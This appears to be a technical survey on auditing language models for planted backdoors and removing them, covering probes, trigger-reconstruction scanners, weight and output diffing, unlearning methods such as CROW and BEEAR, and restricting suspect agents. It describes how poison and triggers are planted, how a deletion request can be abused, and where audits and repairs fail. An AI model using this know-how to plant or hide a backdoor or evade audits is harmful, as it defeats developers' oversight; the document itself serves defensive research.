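*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 99% on sleeper agents. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen misbehaving case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 50%. The result is excellent, but the researchers had planted the models' backdoors themselves. Lamerton and Roger call it an open question whether probes would work on deceptive models that had gone through adversarial training.

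A harmless backdoor planted during pretraining gives a more concrete reason for doubt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin trigger. Probes that identify a text's language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers. The backdoor's signal was at a right angle to the direction that normally separates languages, as in the second example above.

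In the language-switching models with 1 and 8 billion parameters tested in *LLM Forensics* (2026), features in the activations still separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the triggers and could use them to find the right features. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour, so an auditor who finds a feature that responds to a strange phrase has not yet shown that the phrase affects what the model does.

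A hidden goal that the model acquired by generalising from its data may be harder still to find. A sleeper agent's trigger switches it between two distinct states, but a goal that affects the model all the time has no such switch, and the model may not represent what it does as dangerous. Nobody seems to have shown that probes built from general questions can find such a goal.

Probes also work only when the trigger appears in the prompt. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and the probe wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts, an auditor will investigate about 10,000 false alarms for each real case. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use, where real triggers will eventually appear, than for a short audit.

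### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Some auditors try to extract the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's scanner for doing this. The scanner relies on fine-tuned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then often writes out something close to a conversation from its training. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings, collects text fragments that keep recurring, and cuts them into candidate triggers. It places each candidate $x$ before several ordinary prompts $p$ and computes the average over those prompts of

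$$\gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p),$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part. A low total is suspicious.

The attention part is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, as it often does with a real trigger. The entropy part is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token. The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ if 1,000 tokens are equally likely. The divergence part is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer very unlikely. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the output.

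Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the detection method on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeated a hateful sentence after a trigger, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five hateful-sentence models it missed, the method either did not isolate the trigger among the recurring fragments or did not rank the trigger in the top ten.

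Zero false alarms among 13 models is consistent with a true rate as high as about 21%. The final test also requires auditors to have some idea of the planted behaviour. It finds fixed responses by comparing answers with one another, and insecure code by running a program that looks for security flaws, so a planted preference for a brand would need a different test.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor about half the time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner would have more trouble with a backdoor that rarely responds to phrases similar to its trigger.

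Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner requires the model's weights and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may also miss some kinds of backdoor, such as those developers plant to mark a model as their own.

The scanner's dependence on memorisation may be a bigger problem. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Poison from pretraining might be even harder to extract, since the model sees each document only once or a few times among billions of others. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

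Haselhorst and colleagues look instead for prompts close to a trigger. They take a clean public model, which need not be the suspect model's base model, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on other prompts and look for those where the activations differ most.

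One of the suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Prompts that set off this backdoor differed by about 204 standard deviations more than ordinary prompts. Related prompts that did not set it off differed by only 3.7 standard deviations more than ordinary prompts, but they still stood out. An auditor who saw several Harry Potter questions near the top of the list would know to test that topic further.

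The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored the top ten from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups are listed in the best order. Eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for random lists. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, on the assumption that any large collection would contain some. That assumption is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but much less so for a random string. The method also produces a top ten for clean models, so an auditor must still test whether the listed groups lead to a backdoor.

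Auditors who already know what behaviour they fear can search for the circumstances that cause it. Qin, Hua and colleagues did this for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can compare it with the fine-tuned version to find what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each position. They translated this difference into words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. With the difference added, a model that had acquired a preference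 for cats through subliminal learning responded to a request for a joke about a barista with one about "cat coffee".

The researchers gave the activation differences to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been trained to do. With five questions to each model, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions to each. The agent with the activation differences also got the specific details mostly right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

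These success rates probably overstate what an auditor could do with a real model. Each test model had trained on a single narrow subject, and the difference was easy to read because that subject appeared in every example. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably name the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. Also, none of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger.

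Kocher and colleagues' method, Diff Mining, needs only the two models' output scores. For each possible next token $v$ after a text $x$, it computes

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the score that the model turns into a probability. It then counts which tokens most often have the largest increases over many random texts. A model trained on cake recipes may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in an article about football. The increase can be far too small to affect what the model writes, so a conversation would not reveal it.

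Diff Mining worked better than the activation comparison when the fine-tuning text was mixed with unrelated text, including when there was twice as much unrelated text. On models with many planted biases, it found words related to more than a third of them without the auditor having to guess what to ask. That would be a good start for an investigation, but a developer who relied on Diff Mining alone would miss most of the biases.

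*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares these methods on the same backdoored models, together with one that looks directly at the weights. For a matrix of weights, the weight method computes

$$W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each term describes one part of the change. When the input to the matrix matches the pattern $v_i$, the fine-tuned model adds activity in the direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The method translates the few strongest directions $u_i$ into words. For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, a good method should rank "whale" near the top.

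The best version of the weight method ranked a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. On the ordinary whale backdoor, both it and Diff Mining ranked a whale word first out of about 72,600 words. On a version of the backdoor designed to resist output comparison, the weight method still ranked a whale word first, but Diff Mining ranked no whale word higher than 8,582nd. Other changes to the model defeated the weight method but not Diff Mining, so an auditor should use both.

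This kind of ranking doesn't give a detection rate, because the researchers already knew which word to look for. They also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts but only normal answers. For one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, the weight method ranked words about refusal just as high in the control. A search for triggers in the weights sometimes ranked the right one first or second, but it did so in the control too. These methods show what the fine-tuning was about, but an auditor still has to test whether a suspicious phrase changes the model's behaviour.

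All three comparisons need a clean earlier version of the model. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the model from before fine-tuning already has the backdoor, so comparing it with the fine-tuned model may not reveal the backdoor. A developer who saved checkpoints during pretraining could compare those, but an outside auditor rarely gets them.

### When the auditor can read the data

Lamerton and Roger's experiments also show how useful the training data can be. To test the effect of dilution, they trained three more 7-billion-parameter models with poison making up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. They kept the amount of poison roughly constant and added more ordinary conversations.

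| Share of data poisoned | Loyal behaviour when the conditions held | Best detection rate, principal known | Poisoned among conversations with the highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

Diluting the poisoned data had little effect on the loyalty, which is consistent with evidence that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share of the training data. The fixed audit methods found almost nothing. Petri elicited the loyal behaviour in 3 of 300 conversations, and only when it was given both the principal and the activating situation.

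Reading the data worked much better. For the last column, Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rated how concerning they were from 1 to 5. Even in the most diluted dataset, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was poisoned, and an investigator could read all three in a few minutes. But the model missed some of the poison. A sample of 100 from the first dataset should include about 12 poisoned conversations, and only five got the highest rating.

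The poison in this test openly encouraged violence, so anyone who read it would recognise it. It also made up at least 3% of the data. The same inspection would fail on Phantom Transfer data or on a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus. Access to the data helps an auditor most when the dataset is small or when the model's behaviour suggests what to search for.

### What a clean audit proves

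Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, and the model always misbehaves when it does. The chance that 10,000 random prompts all miss it is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.01} \approx 0.99.$$

An auditor who sees 10,000 normal answers has therefore learned almost nothing about this backdoor. To have a 95% chance of seeing the model misbehave at least once, they would need about 3 million prompts, or 6 million if the trigger works only half the time. A product that handles ten million prompts a day would receive the trigger about ten times a day.

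A good guess about the trigger's subject makes the trigger much easier to find. If it occurs in one in a thousand prompts about a certain company's software, 10,000 prompts about that software would have only about a 0.005% chance of missing it. Most of the white-box methods are valuable mainly because they can supply such a guess.

How reassuring a clean result should be depends on how often the audit would have found a real problem. Let $\pi$ be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a planted behaviour, and $d$ the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never gives false alarms, the chance that the model has a planted behaviour after a clean result is

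$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}.$$

Take a collection of public models in which 1% have a backdoor. This figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one.

| Audit with a clean result | Chance of finding the backdoor | Chance that the model still has one |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | – | 1% |
| 10,000 random prompts, trigger in one prompt in a million | 1% | 0.99% |
| Microsoft's scanner, if the backdoor gives a fixed response | 88% | 0.12% |

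The last row applies only to backdoors like those in the scanner's test. In testing, Lamerton and Roger's fixed audits never detected a narrow loyalty to an unknown principal, so a clean result from them would leave the 1% almost unchanged for that kind of loyalty.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models it was tested on, but it could still have a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, only about 15% of the models it flagged in this collection would have a backdoor. The auditor would have to confirm each case by showing that the suspected trigger changes the behaviour of the flagged model but not of a clean one.

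Developers can measure $d$ for their own audits by planting harmless test goals in copies of a model and giving them to auditors who don't know which copies have one, much as Marks and colleagues did. Some copies should have no planted goal, so that developers can also count false alarms. If the auditors find 9 of 10 planted goals, that is a reason to trust a clean result on the real model for goals of a similar kind, planted in a similar way. If all the test goals came from fine-tuning, it is little evidence that the auditors would find a loyalty learned in pretraining.

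## Removing a planted behaviour

A developer who finds a planted behaviour can train the model again, undo part of its training, change the finished weights or limit what the model may do. The choice depends mostly on whether the investigation has found the poisoned examples, the trigger or only some suspicious behaviour.

| Choice | What the developer must know | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
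| Retrain without the poison | Nearly all the poisoned examples | A full training run | Complete if no poison remains |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | When the poison entered training, and which examples to leave out | All the training since then | Complete if the checkpoint and the new data are clean |
| Train further on clean data | Nothing | Low | None |
| Unlearn the poisoned examples | Some or all of them | Up to a tenth of the original training in published tests | None for the usual methods |
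| Train the model to ignore the trigger | The trigger | Low | None |
| Repair the weights without the trigger | Often the kind of behaviour | Minutes for small models | None |
| Restrict the model's use | Which actions would do harm | Lost usefulness | The behaviour remains, but some actions become impossible |

Further training on clean data is the easiest method to try. But in the earlier experiments, some backdoors survived it and others came back later, so it is a poor choice for removing a behaviour that could do serious harm.

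### Retraining and returning to a checkpoint

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) distinguish two versions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Exact unlearning gives the same result as training from scratch without the data. Because training is partly random, this means matching the distribution of possible weights, $A(D \setminus F)$, where $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full training data and $F$ the examples to forget. Approximate unlearning only aims for outputs similar to those of a model retrained without the data.

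Retraining meets the exact definition automatically, but it is slow. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days to pretrain and nine more to post-train. If the poison entered in post-training, the developer can return to the pretrained checkpoint and repeat at most nine days of training.

Poison scattered through pretraining is much harder to undo by going back to an earlier checkpoint. With 250 poisoned documents in random positions, the first appears after about 1/251 of the run, or four and a half hours into the 47 days, so almost no checkpoint is clean. Since 100 documents were too few to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the developer might instead go back to a checkpoint from before the model had seen 100, which could be up to about 19 days in. This is risky because a model that has already seen 99 poisoned documents might need very few more to complete the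 backdoor.

Retraining also fails if the developer hasn't found enough of the poisoned data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested this with image classifiers. They put a small white patch on 500 of 50,000 training pictures and gave all 500 the same wrong label. Retraining did not remove the backdoor even when they left out 80% of the poisoned pictures, because the remaining 100 were enough to plant it again. For language models, too, the number of poisoned examples left probably matters more than the share found, as it does when a filter screens the data.

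Researchers designed most unlearning methods to delete personal data. Removing poison differs mainly in that an attacker won't identify the poisoned examples, whereas someone who asks a company to delete their data can say which data is theirs. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the conclusion that retraining is not the gold standard when poison may remain in the data.

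An attacker can use deletion as part of the attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes someone who adds examples that together have almost no effect on the model, then asks the developer to delete the ones that hide the effect of the rest. A developer should therefore audit a model again after honouring deletion requests, even if nobody suspects poison.

### Unlearning the poisoned examples

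The simplest approximate method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by making the poisoned examples less probable:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{poison}}(\theta).$$

Raising the model's loss on poisoned examples has no natural stopping point. If the model gives a planted token the probability $P$, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-P$, which is 0.1 when $P$ is 0.9 and 0.999 when $P$ has fallen to 0.001. The method therefore pushes hardest after the planted response has practically disappeared. This damages the model's normal abilities, which depend on the same weights. Making the planted answer improbable also doesn't teach the model a good one. Most versions therefore add ordinary training on good data and minimise $L_{\text{good}} - L_{\text{poison}}$.

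Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under very favourable conditions, giving each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. The models were ResNet-18, an image classifier, and GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Some of the poison lowered overall accuracy, some made ResNet-18 misclassify chosen pictures, and some made GPT-2 misjudge reviews that contained a trigger word.

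No method removed all the kinds of poison or consistently came close to retraining. In one test, poison had cut the image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Gradient ascent reduced it further, to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Further training on the clean pictures raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. But this usually failed against poison aimed at particular pictures, which a developer checking only overall accuracy would have missed.

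The team suggests that poisoned examples move a model's weights further than clean examples do, and in a direction at right angles to the clean updates. Clean gradients would then have little effect on the shift, for the same reason that clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place. Their evidence comes from much simpler linear and logistic models, so their explanation may not fully account for the failures in GPT-2.

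Goel and colleagues found one method that worked when only 10% of the poisoned data had been identified. Selective synaptic dampening compares how much each weight matters for the identified poison with how much it matters for the other data, and shrinks the weights with the highest ratios. It removed the white-patch backdoor but cut accuracy on normal pictures by 8.9 percentage points. It failed completely when the manipulation was a large number of swapped cat and dog labels. In the backdoored model, a few weights had ratios of up to about 800, whereas the effect of the label swaps was spread over many weights. A planted preference or persona might be spread out in a similar way, but the study didn't test this.

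These 2024 results concern small models, and newer unlearning methods have not overturned them. *MUBox* (2025) again found that success at removing known poison, in this case from an image classifier, varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. Much of the progress with language models has come from methods that don't need the poisoned examples and start from the model's internal activity or its responses to a trigger.

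### CROW

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, repair a model without knowing the trigger, the poison or the planted behaviour. A language model processes text in a series of layers. In clean models, the team found, the internal activity changes gradually from one layer to the next, while in backdoored models the trigger causes abrupt changes. If $H_t^{(l)}$ is the activity at token $t$ in layer $l$, the inconsistency of that layer over a text of $T$ tokens is

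$$L_{\text{cons}}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\,H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

It is zero if the activity keeps the same direction. CROW takes clean text and disturbs the numbers that represent it slightly, in the way that most increases the average inconsistency. It then fine-tunes the model to stay consistent despite the disturbance, while still predicting the clean text well:

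$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{disturbed}}.$$

The disturbance stands in for the unknown trigger. If each of 32 layers made the disturbance 10% larger, it would end up about 21 times its original size. The penalty is meant to stop this growth before the trigger can change the answer.

The repair used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes on one processor. These are some of the attack success rates, including the least favourable:

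| Planted behaviour | Model | Before | After ordinary clean fine-tuning | After CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sentiment | Llama-2 7B | 65.0% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| Refusing to answer | Llama-2 7B | 94.5% | 98.5% | 19.6% |
| Refusing to answer, composite trigger | Llama-2 13B | 82.2% | 84.2% | 25.0% |
| Inserting a line of code | CodeLlama 7B | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently reduces the rate below 5%, but their results include the 19.6% and 25.0% above. Raising $\alpha$ by 1 brought the 19.6% below 3%, but a developer who didn't know the trigger wouldn't have seen the 19.6% and would have had no reason to raise $\alpha$. Always choosing a high $\alpha$ can make a model less helpful. In the code model, raising it from 5.5 to 11 lowered a helpfulness score from 3.95 to 3.23 out of 10.

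The team planted fairly simple behaviours by fine-tuning the models on a dataset with 500 poisoned instructions. They did not try CROW on poison from pretraining or on a hidden goal, and they say its resistance to an attacker who knows about the defence is untested. Such an attacker could try to plant a backdoor that causes smaller changes between layers.

### BEEAR

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, also work without the trigger, but they require the developer to say which behaviour is unwanted. They noticed that quite different triggers shifted a model's internal activity in a roughly uniform direction. Their method therefore searches for a single shift $\delta$ that makes the model misbehave on many prompts at once. If $y_{\text{bad}}$ is an unwanted answer and $y_{\text{good}}$ the proper one, it looks for

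$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(L\big(x_i,\delta,y_{\text{bad},i}\big) - L\big(x_i,\delta,y_{\text{good},i}\big)\Big),$$

then trains the model to give the proper answers even with $\delta^*$ added, along with normal answers to ordinary prompts. It alternates between the two steps until a general performance score stops changing.

BEEAR's approach is much easier than searching for the trigger's words. For one model, a word search took more than 20 hours and still left an attack success rate of 72%, because it looked for the trigger in the wrong position. BEEAR took about six minutes and reduced the rate to 7.5%.

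The team tested eight backdoored models with 7 billion parameters. Poisoned fine-tuning had made five of them comply with harmful requests, and the repair cut the attack's success rate in these models from 76–83% to 0–7.5%. For two models that Rando and Tramèr had backdoored through preference ratings, the rate fell from more than 90% to 0.8%. The last model followed the insecure-code design of *Sleeper Agents*. With the trigger present, it wrote insecure code in 8 of 17 tasks before the repair and in none afterwards.

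Zero out of 17 is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. For that model, the team also took its examples of unwanted behaviour from a held-out part of the attacker's own dataset, which a real developer is unlikely to have. For the harmful-request models, the team needed much less, because the single word "Sure" could represent the unwanted answer.

Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to do worse when the developer guesses the wrong behaviour, for example by training the model not to comply with harmful requests when the attacker wanted it to insert certain web addresses. A loyalty to an unknown person would be even harder to describe in advance. They did not test BEEAR on planted preferences or on backdoors introduced during pretraining.

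### Removing an unknown backdoor through a known one

Two teams tried a different approach in 2026. They planted a backdoor of their own and then removed it, because this might also weaken an attacker's backdoor if the two share internal mechanisms.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first checked whether different triggers work through the same internal mechanism. They measured the average change each trigger caused in the model's internal activity and compared the directions. For two triggers of the same type that both made a model comply with harmful requests, the cosine similarity in the middle and later layers was between 0.8 and 1. Between a fixed phrase and a trigger made of a writing style or sentence structure, it was still between 0.6 and 0.8. Some of this similarity may reflect the similar answers the triggers produced.

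One defence plants a dummy backdoor with 200 examples, then removes it with another 200 that pair its trigger with refusals. In experiments on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, this also substantially reduced the success rate of an attacker's unknown backdoor, while representative earlier defences often left too much of the backdoor or made the model less useful. But the method requires the developer to know the attacker's aim. The main test also counted an attack as successful whenever the answer to a harmful request lacked the usual words of refusal, so it doesn't show whether the method works on subtler behaviour.

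In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors with different aims, such as switching to French, writing in capitals or producing the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text, inserting its trigger into 1% of the samples and leaving the normal continuation after it.

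In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or the ones that changed capitals also suppressed the French one. Training for the same number of steps on clean text without any trigger had no effect, so the suppression wasn't ordinary forgetting. In every model, however, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. A planted command that is always the same, which is one of the more dangerous things to plant in a coding agent, might resist removal for the same reason. A developer trying this method should therefore plant several kinds of dummy backdoor, including one with a fixed output.

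### Distilling a model after unlearning

All these repairs keep most of the original weights, so they may leave in place what produces the behaviour. Lee and colleagues showed this with an ability instead of a backdoor. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical "oracle" on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model picked up the language much faster than the oracle.

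A third model was distilled from the oracle, meaning that it started from random weights and learned to copy the oracle's outputs. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method and distilled the result into a fresh model. In the language tests, this made the ability much harder to bring back.

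Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed one:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ its scale. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old weights and requires more training afterwards. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, at 60% to 80% of the computing cost. The savings are therefore modest. On Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model, it lowered a general knowledge score by 4.9% on average, perhaps because the team distilled on very little text.

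Distillation should work well against a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the distillation text, because the new model never sees the triggered response. However, a developer who distils on the original pretraining corpus would include the poisoned documents, and a teacher that still reacted to the trigger could pass the backdoor on. Planted preferences are a bigger worry because of subliminal learning, especially as the damaged copy starts with some of the teacher's weights. Lee and colleagues tested only abilities, so their results don't show whether distillation would remove a preference.

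### Telling removal from suppression

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which studies removal when the trigger is known, gives a useful definition of success. Let $x$ be a prompt, $\tau(x)$ the same prompt with the trigger, $\theta$ the backdoored model and $\theta'$ the repaired one. Then the repair should achieve

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

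Under this definition, a repaired model answers as though the trigger were absent, and its ordinary answers stay the same. This is stricter than requiring a low attack success rate, since a model that writes nonsense after the trigger would still fail. The definition doesn't work for a planted preference without a trigger, because the backdoored model has no normal answers to compare with.

The developer should also try paraphrases, fragments and spelling changes of the trigger, and place it at different positions in the prompt. *The Unseen Threat* found that unlearned models may still recognise slightly altered versions of the forgotten examples when a retrained model does not. Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* had the opposite problem. It stopped the behaviour on prompts that resembled the trigger but left the real trigger working. Testing only the exact trigger or only variations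 of it would miss one of these failures.

A little retraining can show whether the behaviour is still close to the surface. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the repaired model on a few poisoned examples and measures how fast the behaviour returns. A model that never had the backdoor must get the same training, because about 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant one in a clean Llama model. Lee and colleagues' measure of robustness suits this test. If $S$ is the attack success rate after the retraining, the score is

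$$R = \frac{S_{\text{repaired}} - S_{\text{suppressed}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{suppressed}}},$$

where "suppressed" is a model after a shallow repair, such as gradient ascent alone. Suppose the rates are 80% for the suppressed model, 10% for the clean one and 24% for the repaired one. Then $R = 0.8$, so the repair has closed most of the gap. Lee and colleagues used several learning rates and judged each model by its worst result, which is wise because one gentle setting could miss a backdoor that another would revive.

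Fast relearning is a warning that harmless training might also bring the behaviour back, as happened with the Llama models that had learned to answer like pirates. It is not an attack in itself, because anyone who can fine-tune the model on poisoned data could plant a new backdoor anyway. The developer should therefore fine-tune another copy on clean data and check at several points whether the behaviour has returned. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can run this test only on dummy backdoors they planted themselves.

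Pawelczyk and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on the planted behaviour. Before training, they add random noise $\xi$ to some examples and keep a record of it. After unlearning those examples, they compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the original input and measure

$$I = \frac{g\cdot\xi}{\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, $I$ averages zero. Most of the unlearning methods looked successful on a standard test that tries to guess from the loss whether an example was in the training data, yet this measurement found traces in every case. It tests the unlearning method, though, so a good result on noise is no proof that the method has removed an attacker's backdoor.

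Finally, the developer has to check whether the repair has made the model less capable. Many of these studies use MT-Bench, in which another language model scores answers to a set of questions. Zeng and colleagues warn that it mainly measures style and may miss a loss of reasoning ability. One of their backdoored Llama models rose from 3.62 to 4.23 after the repair, still well below the original Llama's 6.37. A developer should compare the repaired model with a clean one wherever possible, and test knowledge, reasoning and coding as well as conversation.

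### Restricting a model that cannot be cleared

Sometimes the developer can't retrain the model or show that a repair has worked. A company that downloaded the model may not have the training data. If no other model will do, it can still limit the harm by taking away the permissions the planted behaviour would need.

The credential-stealing backdoor in the *SilentCall* experiments fails if the agent has no credentials to read or no way to contact the attacker's server. A backdoor that downloads and starts a program fails if the agent runs in an isolated environment that blocks unknown addresses. These limits work even when nobody knows the trigger. However, if the agent can reach only approved addresses, an attacker may still be able to collect data through an approved site that many people use, such as a public code repository.

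Requiring a person to approve risky actions is weaker protection. When a user has asked an agent to set up software, downloading and running an installer looks normal. The person approving it would have to check where the program comes from, and would soon stop checking if the agent asked fifty times a day. Approval is better reserved for a few rare, hard-to-undo actions, such as changing access rights or deploying code.

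If the developer knows the trigger, they can use a filter to reject any input that contains it while they work on a repair. The filter should cover files, web pages and tool output as well as users' messages. It will still miss variations of the trigger the developer hasn't thought of.

Restricting a model's permissions does little to prevent harm from the text it writes. A model with no network access can still write insecure code that a programmer copies into a product, or favour one company in its advice. For such behaviours, the developer has to bar the model from the affected subjects or have someone check its work independently. A second model is a poor checker if it was trained on the first model's output or on the same poisoned data.

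The developer should also not use the suspect model to write training data for other models, grade their answers or help build its successor. Otherwise, those models could learn the planted behaviour and keep it after the developer withdraws the suspect model.
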